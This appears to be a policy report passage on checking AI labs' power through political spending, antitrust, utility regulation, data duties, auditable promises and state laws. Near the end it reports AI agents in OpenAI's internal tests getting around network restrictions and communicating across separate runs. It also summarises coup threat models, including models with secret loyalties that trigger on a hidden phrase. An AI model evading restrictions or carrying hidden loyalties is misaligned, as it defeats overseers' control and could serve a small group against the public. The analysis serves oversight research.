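Labs and their leaders have also tried to influence who writes the rules. The biggest effort is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates). It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It supports a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety bill.

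Anthropic has funded the opposing side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action. The group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and it opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the recipient supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and others | Leading the Future | About $125 million raised in 2025 | One national framework, few state rules |
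| The Brockmans | MAGA Inc. | $25 million in 2025 | President Trump |
| Meta | Its own political groups | About $65 million by early 2026 | State candidates friendly to AI |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | AI safeguards, including state laws |

These amounts predate most of the campaign for the November 2026 midterms, so the final totals are certainly higher. Ordinary lobbying costs much less. In federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million, and Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported about $26 million.

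The sums labs have spent on politics are small for companies of their size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $20 million on compute roughly every five hours. A lab that decided an election was vital to its future could outspend almost any other interest group in the country, and super PAC law would allow it.

Political spending has had mixed results so far. In July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted such a ban. In December, New York's governor signed Bores's bill, but only after weakening it. The same month, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave opponents of those laws part of what Congress had refused them. It is hard to know how much of this any donor caused, because politicians have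 their own views about AI and donors often supported people who already agreed with them.

### Who needs whom?

In these conflicts, the labs were much better at refusing than at making others act. Anthropic could withhold its consent from the defence department and keep Mythos from the public, but it could not make the department buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. The federal government could both refuse to buy and make a lab take its best models offline overnight.

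The government had an advantage over Anthropic partly because labs compete. OpenAI was ready to sign within hours, so the department lost much less by giving up Claude. Competition between labs normally protects customers, and here it helped a military that wanted fewer restrictions. If Anthropic had been the only good supplier, it would have had far more bargaining power. But Hegseth would also have had much more reason to use the Defense Production Act, and the dispute could have ended with something close to state control of the company.

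The government needs the labs as well. Officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and wanted Mythos as soon as they learned what it could do. That dependence will probably grow as the models improve. It protects the labs as a group more than it protects any one of them, since the government can punish one lab and buy from another.

The labs therefore do not act as one political force. Anthropic sued the administration, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a group that supports it. Amodei told his staff that the department disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. There is no evidence that Brockman's donation helped OpenAI win its contract, and Hegseth had an obvious reason to prefer a company that accepted his terms.

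Open conflicts are also a biased sample. They end up in court because a lab and a government disagreed, and a court makes both sides explain themselves. A lab that quietly gave officials whatever they asked for in return for contracts and light regulation would leave no court judgment. That kind of partnership could concentrate far more power than Anthropic's refusal did.

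## Could competition law or utility regulation check the labs?

Most governments already have two ways to control private companies that people cannot avoid dealing with. Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, mostly works through individual cases, in which an agency or a rival tries to show that a company has harmed competition. Utility regulation sets rules for a whole industry in advance and usually accepts that a few companies will keep dominating it.

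### Railways and grain elevators

The classic American case on utility regulation is Munn v. Illinois, which the Supreme Court decided in 1877. Grain from much of the Midwest passed through Chicago on its way east. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen large grain elevators and agreed on their charges each year. Illinois capped the charge for storage at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Two elevator owners, Ira Munn and George Scott, argued that the cap took their property, but the Court ruled against them 7 to 2. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that the elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce", and that people who put their property to such a use must accept some public control of it.

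Justice Stephen Field objected that this reasoning would let a legislature fix the price of almost anything, and he was more or less right. In 1934 the court let New York set the price of milk, even though many farmers and dealers sold it, and American legislatures have had wide freedom to regulate prices ever since. So the main question for AI is whether utility regulation would be a good idea.

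Railways had similar power over the farms and factories along their lines. Some gave secret discounts to favoured customers, which helped Rockefeller's Standard Oil undercut smaller refiners. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 made railways publish their rates and banned this favouritism. In 1906 Congress also barred them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines had an incentive to treat competing mines badly.

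The usual grounds for treating a company as a utility are that people need its service, its fixed costs are high, and customers have no practical alternative. Need alone is not enough, since everyone needs bread but a town with ten bakers doesn't have to regulate the price of a loaf. Fixed costs matter because a second railway beside the first would double the cost of the track without adding any freight, so competition tends to end in bankruptcy or a merger.

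### Chips, cloud services and models

Sitaraman and Narechania argue in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI industry resemble utilities. They wrote in 2023, so their market figures are old, but their method of examining the industry one layer at a time still works. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, warns that a concentrated market does not prove market power, because a company may have won its customers by being more efficient. Market power at each layer depends on how easily buyers can use something else.

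Chips pass the first two tests easily. Nobody can train or run a large model without them, and a single machine for printing the most advanced ones cost $150 million to $200 million. Alternatives are scarcest far up the supply chain. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes those machines, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips. Nvidia, which designs chips but does not manufacture them, has real competition from Google's and Amazon's designs. The argument for utility status is therefore strongest for ASML and TSMC, over which an American regulator has the least direct authority. Buyers also keep the chips they purchase, so a chipmaker can refuse new orders but normally cannot cut off the use of chips it has already delivered, whereas an electricity company can cut off a house.

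Cloud services fit better. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing capacity in Britain and the European Economic Area, and that both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. A new competitor would have to spend heavily on datacenters and could recover little of that money if it failed.

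But those customers are mostly ordinary businesses. The CMA found that renting AI chips was a separate business with few buyers, mainly model developers. Anthropic can move its work between several suppliers, so it is in a much stronger position than a hospital whose records have been in one company's cloud for ten years. A startup or university that needs AI chips is closer to the hospital.

The case for utility regulation is weakest for models. Customers can choose among several labs, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. Many businesses could still manage without a leading model, although fewer can each year. Models do have high fixed costs, and Sitaraman and Narechania think machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to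 Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the research organisation RAND also found some of those characteristics. The case for regulation would quickly become stronger if one lab pulled far ahead because AI was speeding up its research.

For now, utility regulation would bind OpenAI and Anthropic much less than the companies that rent datacenters to them.

### A supplier that is also a shareholder and a rival

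The US Federal Trade Commission studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. It noted that all three cloud companies also develop their own models.

Google, for example, rents compute to Anthropic, owns part of it, and sells Gemini in competition with Claude. Suppose a business will pay $20 million a year for an AI service. Providing the compute for it costs Google $5 million, and Google would charge Anthropic $9 million to rent that compute. Suppose also that Google owns 14% of Anthropic and that there are no other costs.

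| Who wins the customer | What Google earns |
|---|---|
| Google, with Gemini | $15 million |
| Anthropic, with Claude on Google's chips | $4 million from the compute, plus $1.5 million as its share of Anthropic's $11 million profit |
| A lab that uses another company's chips | Nothing |

In this invented case, Google would much rather win the customer itself, so it has a reason to give Anthropic fewer chips or worse terms. But it would rather lose the customer to Anthropic than to anyone else, so it also has a reason to favor Anthropic over other labs that want its chips. A startup in which Google owns no shares could lose out to both Google and Anthropic.

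### Separating datacenters from models

Sitaraman and Narechania suggest several remedies from utility law. The most drastic is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business, as Congress barred railways from carrying their own coal. Under such a rule, cloud companies could rent out computing capacity but could not compete with the customers who use it to build models.

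Google would have to give up either its cloud business or DeepMind. Amazon and Microsoft would have to stop developing models, and SpaceX could not both run a lab and rent a datacenter to Anthropic. A strict version would also make the cloud companies sell their shares in labs. Sitaraman and Narechania would let a cloud company keep designing chips if regulators decided this was useful, so Google's cloud business could keep its TPUs.

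The great advantage of separation is that it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business, rather than examine thousands of decisions about who got which chips.

Its effect on the labs' power is mixed. DeepMind would for the first time depend on a supplier that could refuse to supply it. Anthropic would become more independent, because it would no longer have to worry that its suppliers were holding back chips to help their own models. But it would also lose some of its richest investors, and it is not obvious who would replace them.

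The same principle could separate models from the applications built on them. OpenAI would have to sell ChatGPT, and no company would have both a leading model and a direct audience of hundreds of millions. Amodei was worried about that combination, and separation would break it up far more directly than a rule about datacenters would. But whoever bought ChatGPT would still have the audience, and could slant the answers by changing the system prompt.

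### Equal terms for every customer

A milder remedy lets a company stay in both businesses but requires it to treat competitors as it treats itself. Sitaraman and Narechania would make cloud companies accept all customers and publish uniform prices. Large labs currently negotiate their own deals. Under these rules, Google would have to offer any comparable buyer the terms it gives Anthropic, and charge DeepMind the same prices.

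An equal-price rule may not achieve much by itself. Suppose Google raises the price of the compute in the example from $9 million to $15 million for everyone. Anthropic's profit falls from $11 million to $5 million. DeepMind also pays the higher price, but the money goes to Google, so Google still makes $15 million when Gemini wins the customer. The rule protects Anthropic only if a regulator also limits the price.

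Something like this has already happened in business software. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for its software than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers. Both passed on at least part of the cost, so customers generally thought running Microsoft software was more expensive on Amazon's and Google's clouds than on Microsoft's.

Shortages cause a different problem. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips available, and its own lab and a competitor each order 100,000. If the company must fill the same fraction of every order, each lab gets 50,000, but the company's lab could get 75,000 by ordering 300,000. To prevent this, regulators would have to judge how many chips each lab needs, and they would know far less about that than the labs do.

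Sitaraman and Narechania would consider similar rules for models. A lab would then have to sell access to startups on the same terms whether or not they competed with its products. If the rule also covered restricted models, Anthropic could not have given JPMorgan Chase early access to Mythos while refusing other banks that met the same conditions.

However, a strict duty to serve everyone would stop a lab from withholding a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, and might have forced Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". Any sensible rule would need exceptions for dangerous models and uses. If the labs decided when those exceptions applied, they would keep much of the discretion that the rule was meant to remove.

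### Making it easier to leave

Interoperability rules require companies to make their products work together or to make it easier for customers to switch between companies. Sitaraman and Narechania compare them to the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change phone company. A cloud company would have to support common technical standards, so that a developer could train a model on one company's machines and run it on another's. A similar rule might require labs to export a user's chats and saved memories in a form that any rival assistant could read.

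Sitaraman and Narechania also suggest federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its own data. The aim is to give everyone the improvements from everyone's users, so a lab would have to share much of the benefit of its own audience with competitors. But the evidence that audience size gives a lab a decisive advantage is weak, so this seems like a lot of trouble for a fairly small problem. Federated learning might be more useful for coding sessions than for ordinary chats.

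Sitaraman and Narechania also propose a public option, in which a government offers computing capacity at a set price alongside private companies. Cloud companies would not have to change anything, but their customers could leave for the public service. Sitaraman and Narechania warn that if the government merely rented the capacity from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it would strengthen those companies.

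### What regulators have done so far

Regulators have concentrated on cloud services.

| Authority | Main concern | Action so far | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC (United States) | Partnerships between cloud companies and labs | Staff report, January 2025 | Unclear |
| CMA (Britain) | Amazon's and Microsoft's market power in cloud services | Voluntary commitments, March 2026 | Progress update in spring 2027 |
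| European Commission (EU) | Businesses' dependence on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Both clouds became subject to the Digital Markets Act, December 2026 | Six months to comply |

The FTC has done the least. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over information about the three partnerships. A year later, when investment in the partnerships had passed $20 billion, its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which does not assess whether anyone broke the law. According to Tech Monitor, the staff's main concerns were that the deals could leave other developers short of computing resources and engineers, make it harder for labs to change supplier, and give cloud companies access to sensitive information about the labs' work. The report appeared in the last days of the Biden administration. In August 2025, Troutman's *Cloud and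 Competition Policy* (2025) called its significance under President Trump uncertain.

In Britain, the 2025 investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have let it impose binding rules on them. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report* describes both companies' criticism of the findings. The CMA instead accepted promises from both companies to stop charging customers who move their data to another provider and to connect their datacenters directly to competitors', according to its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Tech Policy Press points out that these commitments are not binding and came three years after the investigation began.

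AWS and Microsoft have kept at least some of their commitments. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, by October both had dropped the switching fees and connected their datacenters to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across different clouds, and has not ruled out a full investigation.

The same month, it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, including Windows and Office. A final decision is due by February 13, 2027. One question is whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably benefit from a rule protecting that choice, since both sell AI tools to businesses.

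The EU has gone furthest with its Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", large digital companies that other businesses need in order to reach their customers. A service normally qualifies if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, among other conditions. Cloud companies had avoided these duties because they mostly sell to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). On December 8, 2026, after a year-long investigation, the Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services anyway.

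Amazon and Microsoft will have to let customers move their data continuously to another provider and switch between software services on their clouds. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual turnover. But Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other duties suit cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law is the right tool for them. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google.

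The British and European regulators seem to disagree about how much AI matters to customers choosing a cloud provider. In July 2025 the CMA found that it played a limited role. Eleven months later the European Commission took the preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships were "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The market may have changed that quickly, or the two regulators may have asked different customers. If the Commission is right, a cloud company's partnership with a lab also helps it sell its other cloud services.

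None of these measures requires the labs to do anything. They may not help the labs much as customers either, because Anthropic is tied to Amazon mainly by its promise to pay at least $110 billion, which it would still owe even if moving its data were free. The CMA examined spending commitments in general, though not Anthropic's, and concluded that they did not currently harm competition.

### Is the market already doing the job?

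Critics of utility regulation can say that AI is nothing like a grain elevator. Labs keep releasing better models, new companies still enter the market, and Amazon gives Ergo away. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues more generally that dominant companies rarely stay dominant, because new technologies and business models displace them.

This is a good argument against regulating the price of models. A regulator who spent 2023 working out a fair price for GPT-4 would have been supervising a product that few customers wanted two years later. The argument is much less convincing for cloud services, where Amazon and Microsoft have led the market for nearly two decades.

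New technology doesn't always displace the old leaders. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, points out that monopolists fight hardest when new technology threatens them. Facebook was struggling to adapt to mobile phones, so it bought Instagram. Microsoft saw that the web browser might make its operating system less important, so it worked to shut out Netscape. In AI, the existing giants had an easier time, because OpenAI needed more computing power than it could afford and went to Microsoft for it. Ordinary competition law could prevent some mergers and exclusive deals of this kind without regulating any company as a utility. In *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, von Thun and Hanley go further and call for governments to break up the largest companies.

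### Who would write the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its regulator. The R Street Institute essay describes how this could happen in AI. Lawmakers who know little about the technology ask the leading companies for advice, and the resulting rules keep out new competitors.

Utility regulation has a bad record of checking powerful companies. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He thought it would satisfy "the popular clamor" for supervision that would be "almost entirely nominal". Between 1938 and 1978, the board that regulated American airlines let no new company join the major carriers.

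Licences are especially risky. Sitaraman and Narechania include them among their tools, partly for safety and partly to avoid the waste of several companies building the same expensive thing. But the second reason amounts to protecting existing companies from newcomers. Compliance costs can also protect them. A licence that cost $50 million a year to maintain would take about seven hours of Anthropic's revenue, but a quarter of the annual revenue of a startup making $200 million.

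Rules that apply only to the largest companies, like most of those in the Digital Markets Act, avoid this problem. Structural separation is also harder to capture than licensing or price regulation, because a simple ban gives companies less to negotiate about every year, though they would still lobby hard over who it covers.

### Would anyone still build the datacenters?

Price regulation could discourage investment. A regulator usually lets a utility charge enough to cover its costs and earn a reasonable return, but AI investments can fail completely. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on each of two datacenters, and one turns out to be worthless. If the regulator lets the other earn back its cost plus 10%, the company recovers only $11 billion of the $20 billion it spent, and investors who expected that result would not fund the datacenters.

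Electricity companies accept limited returns because they usually have a guaranteed set of customers. A regulator could offer a lab or cloud company the same deal, but only by protecting it from competitors. A guaranteed return on whatever a company builds also gives it a reason to build too much, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962. So price regulation could produce too few datacenters or too many, depending on how the regulator sets the return.

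Separation, equal treatment and easier switching harm investment less, because a company can still make a large profit if its investment succeeds. But under separation, labs would lose the money that cloud companies now put into them. People who think AI is advancing too fast may not mind.

### Competition and safety

More competition could make labs less careful. A lab with a two-year lead can spend six months testing a model and stay ahead, but it would fall behind if its lead were only three months.

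Competition law could also prevent labs from solving this together. If all the leading labs agreed to delay their next models until they had better safeguards, a court might treat it as competitors agreeing to restrict supply. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* cites American competition authorities' own warning that companies may avoid useful cooperation because they think the law is hostile to it. It also quotes Anthropic asking for clearer rules on when labs may work together on safety standards. A narrow legal exemption could help, for example by letting labs share test results and agree on safeguards, but not on prices or customers. A regulator would need to watch closely, since an agreement to delay new models also lets every lab earn money from its old ones for longer.

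The remedies differ in how much racing they would cause. Giving startups cheap compute would probably create new labs, but stopping Google from favouring DeepMind in its datacenters need not. A single dominant lab would have time to be careful but might not be, and it would have far more power than any lab has now.

### Slanted answers and unreleased models

All of these remedies deal mainly with market power and do much less about a lab's power over its users. A lab could comply with a rule to treat all customers equally while its chatbot gives everyone the same slanted answer about an election. A user who takes her chat history to another lab still leaves a copy with the first, at least until she asks for it to be deleted and the lab complies.

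They also have little effect on what a lab does with a model it doesn't sell. A duty to serve everyone applies only to services a company offers to the public, so it wouldn't cover a lab's best model if the lab used it only for its own research or to search other people's software for weaknesses.

Lower profits might reduce the labs' political spending, as Sitaraman and Narechania, who worry that economic power turns into political power, would hope. But labs can spend investors' money on politics long before they have a monopoly. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and could still easily have afforded another $20 million donation.

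Utility status could even make labs more vulnerable to government pressure. A government that sets a company's prices and renews its licence can threaten it with worse terms. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a lab in that position might decide it was safer to give officials whatever they asked for.

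## What limits could be set on how labs use computing power and user data?

Competition law does little to limit how a lab uses its customers' secrets or its own computers. Conduct rules could limit both by forbidding particular acts, whatever the company's market share.

### A duty of loyalty to users

The best-known proposal for user data comes from Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), he started from the rules for doctors, lawyers and accountants. These professionals are fiduciaries, who hold something valuable for another person and must manage it carefully and loyally. A lawyer may not reveal or exploit a client's secrets, and the client can sue if it happens. Balkin argued that the law could impose similar duties on online services that depend on the same kind of trust, even if their terms of service promise nothing. In *The Fiduciary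 Model of Privacy* (2020), he described duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty that "run with the data", so a company that passes data on must make sure the recipient honours them too.

The comparison with a doctor fits a chatbot better than it fits Facebook, which Balkin also had in mind. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a tremor is doing roughly what she would do at a clinic. In written answers to US senators, the privacy scholar Hartzog (2023) said that the more exposed people are to language models, "the more loyalty, care, and confidentiality lawmakers should demand" from the companies deploying them.

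A fiduciary duty might have helped Tristan Buckmaster, the mathematician who could not find out whether OpenAI had trained on his drafts. A lab that used a customer's unpublished proof to beat him to the result would clearly breach its duty of loyalty, because it would be benefiting at his expense. Under such a duty, Buckmaster could have sued, and if he had enough evidence to get the case started, a court could have ordered OpenAI to disclose its training records.

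The duty's effect on advertising is less clear. A doctor who took money to recommend a drug would be in serious trouble, but Balkin would not hold every website to a doctor's standard. He thought the duties should match the service and the dependence it creates. A court might let OpenAI use someone's chats to advertise boots to her, but not a tremor remedy.

The best-known objection comes from Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders. If a company earns its money by exploiting user data, directors who protect the users will cost the stockholders money. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) quotes Khan and Pozen's worry that Facebook's directors would be in the "untenable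 position" of having to break one duty to fulfil the other.

Balkin replied that duties to shareholders have never entitled directors to break the law. Shareholders cannot demand that a chemical company dump its waste in a river, even if dumping would make more money. Tuch (2021) developed this reply in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. The corporation would owe the new duty to its users, the directors would keep their existing duties to shareholders, and corporate law would require the directors to make the company comply. Listed fund managers already work this way. They could earn more by steering clients into their most expensive funds, but their shareholders have no legal complaint when the law prevents this.

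This reply is convincing, but it assumes that a law creates the duty. Serwin, Richards and colleagues, in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, thought national legislation unlikely in the near term. Balkin had suggested that companies could voluntarily accept fiduciary status in return for tax breaks or legal immunities. A lab might like that bargain, but it would presumably accept only duties whose burden was smaller than the benefit of the immunities.

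Khan and Pozen's other objection is stronger. They feared that the idea would encourage an "enervating complacency" about the structural power of large platforms. Balkin had written that the duty depends on trust, not size, so a two-person therapy app would owe it, and having hundreds of millions of users would not increase what OpenAI owes them. The duty therefore limits how a lab treats each user but does not restrict its datacenters or political donations. Pozen's *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019) noted that Mark Zuckerberg had "sounded supportive notes", which may suggest that Facebook did not expect the duty to burden it much. Balkin answered that fiduciary duties can exist alongside competition law. Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) while it studied the cloud companies' partnerships with labs.

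A data rule also needs a penalty that removes the benefit of breaking it. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face recognition models it had built from users' photos. The same order against a lab could destroy a model that cost billions of dollars, so a regulator would probably hesitate to issue it. If labs had to record which user data went into each model and keep earlier versions, a regulator could order a lab to retrain from a version that predates the misused data, which is a much more believable threat.

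### Moving data, and selling it to the state

Data portability is the right to take one's data to another company. European privacy law already entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided, and some labs also let users export and import chats. But European regulators have read the right as excluding what an assistant infers, such as a note ChatGPT saves that a user is anxious about her health. Such notes are a large part of what makes an assistant someone has used for a long time more useful than a new one. A law that covered them would make it easier to leave a lab, but it would also make fraud more damaging, since one careless click could send years of private conversations to a stranger's app.

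Governments can buy personal data. In 2018 the US Supreme Court decided that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. American agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without a warrant, and in January 2024 the National Security Agency acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use. Amodei wants to close this loophole because AI makes bulk analysis of the data far more revealing. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the loophole, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not pass it.

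A ban on buying chat records would still let a lab give them away. A lab could also search the records itself and sell the results. For example, it could send an agency a list of people in a city who were planning to join a protest, without handing over any transcripts. There is no evidence that any lab has offered such a service. To close both gaps, a ban would have to cover the records and any analysis of them, whether sold or given away.

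Balkin's theory would also help protect user data from government requests. American courts have usually held that people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. Balkin suggested that people can reasonably expect a fiduciary to keep their secrets, and that a government request for that information might therefore count as a search and require a warrant.

### Three promises and how to check them

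In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggested that labs might publicly commit not to do certain things, such as privately building or stockpiling military hardware, letting single individuals use large amounts of compute "in unaccountable ways", or using their products as propaganda to turn public opinion in their own favour. He gave the idea one sentence and did not explain how anyone would check that labs kept these commitments.

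A promise not to acquire military hardware would be the easiest to check, because hardware takes up space and has to be bought. Auditors could read purchase records, including those of subsidiaries, and visit warehouses. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspections of each other's missile sites, which was surely harder to arrange. The promise would need a list of forbidden items, since delivery drones and armed drones share many parts.

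Hardware may be the wrong thing to count, though. A model like Anthropic's Mythos could find thousands of software weaknesses, and a lab that kept them secret would have a weapon that fits on a laptop. A lab could promise to report each weakness to the software's maker within, say, 90 days, and an auditor could compare what the model found with what the lab reported.

A workable promise about compute would require a log of every large job that records who started it, how many chips it used, what it was for and who else approved it. Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.19 million H100s, or roughly 857 million H100-hours in a 30-day month. The cloud companies bill for that capacity, so an auditor could compare the bills with the log. If the log accounted for only 847 million hours, the missing 10 million could run almost 14,000 H100s all month. Idle machines could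 explain a gap like that, so the log would have to record them too.

The limit should apply to each person's total use as well as to each job. Suppose any job that used more than 1% of Anthropic's capacity, or 11,900 chips, needed a second signature. One person could still use 12,000 chips without approval by starting 40 jobs of 300 chips each. Google presents a different problem because it owns its hardware, so there is no outside supplier's bill to check against the log.

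A log also shows who used the chips but not what they did with them. Labs themselves have had trouble working out what their chips were being used for. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have been separate. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider would therefore need to read samples of the work.

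An auditor could check a model for propaganda by asking it matching questions thousands of times, for example about one AI bill that the lab supports and another that it opposes, or about the lab's safety record and a competitor's. With 10,000 answers on each side, the auditor could detect a tilt of two or three percentage points. But somebody has to decide what an untilted answer looks like. If Claude speaks well of mandatory testing, Anthropic may have trained it to, or the experts whose work it learned from may favour testing. To tell which, the auditor would need to see the training instructions and the hidden prompts.

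In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment. The evaluators' job is to look for dangerous models, but they could also check compute logs and political slant with little extra work.

A lab can always withdraw a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not proceed safely, and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* concluded that voluntary commitments "simply won't work". Public promises do have some legal force, so this is slightly too strong. An American company that tells consumers one thing and does another may be guilty of deception, and Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, also has investors who could sue if it misled them. But these laws mostly catch labs that break their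 promises secretly, and would not stop a lab from announcing that a promise no longer applied. Amodei suggested that the commitments might become part of corporate governance, which would help only if someone other than the lab's leaders could block their removal.

### Making a coup harder

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, considered how a small group, such as the leaders of an AI lab, could use AI to seize control of a state. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom refuse. If AI systems can do those jobs, the plotters no longer need these people. AI could also replace staff inside a lab, where those who object or talk to journalists are currently one of the better protections against a slanted model.

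Their safeguards, in general terms, are these:

- Labs should train models not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and should apply this to the copies that their own executives use.
- Outside experts should examine models for secret loyalties, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person, and labs should have security strong enough to stop an insider from adding one.
- Labs should disclose what their best models can do and how they use their compute.
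- Several independent bodies should have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group has them alone.

There is good reason to worry about secret loyalties because, unlike the clumsy change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, they might never show in public. A model could behave perfectly in every test and change only when it received a phrase known to one person. Searching for that phrase from outside is close to hopeless, so the practical defence is to control who can alter the training data and record every change.

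Giving more bodies access also conflicts with the ordinary safety practice of letting as few people as possible use a dangerous model. A sensible compromise would be to give access to a few bodies that have reason to watch each other, such as a court-appointed inspector and a legislative committee. Instead, Anthropic chose which companies could use Mythos, and then the Commerce Department took over that choice.

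Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller first step that a single lab could take. The lab would name the person responsible for each major decision, record who objected beforehand, and publish two numbers: how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. They acknowledge that this would not give outsiders control, and say that at most labs today an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

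### Do the laws bind the owner or the product?

Laws can give outsiders the power to stop a lab from doing something, but most AI laws deal with dangerous models rather than with how labs use computing power and user data. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that rules borrowed from product safety leave the concentration of power and the control of infrastructure "comparatively underexamined", because regulators look at a system after its maker has made the main decisions. They propose treating some AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and companies. That seems unhelpful for limiting what labs do, since a person changed Grok's prompt, not Grok itself.

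| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Does it limit the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents | Slightly, since it covers internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Slightly |
| EU AI Act | In force for large models | Assess and reduce serious risks | Partly, since it bans some kinds of manipulation |
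| Amodei's testing plan | Proposal | Independent tests, with government power to block release | Hardly |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | State standards, tests during training, emergency shutdowns | Yes, through a cap on self-improving AI |
| US federal government | No general law | The White House demands incident reports | Only through pressure |

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, lets each lab design its own safety practices but requires it to publish and follow them. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects some employees who report dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes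 the law as a way to gather evidence for better laws later.

This provision comes closest to regulating the owner, because it covers what a lab does with a model nobody else has. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a few specified causes. A lab that used an unreleased model to plan a campaign against an unfriendly senator would not have to report it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

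New York copied much of this. The RAISE Act sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that first passed the legislature also included a rule about products, a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's changes removed it.

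Amodei's plan is stronger than either state law because it would let the government block or reverse a release. The testers could be officials, as in aviation, or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. He also asks for protection against political favouritism in these decisions, which Anthropic has good reason to want. But the aviation comparison doesn't fit a lab's internal use of its models, because a model can do an enormous amount of work for its owner without being released, while an aircraft kept in its hangar carries no passengers. Automated AI research is one of the four risks in the plan, yet a lab could take that risk without releasing anything.

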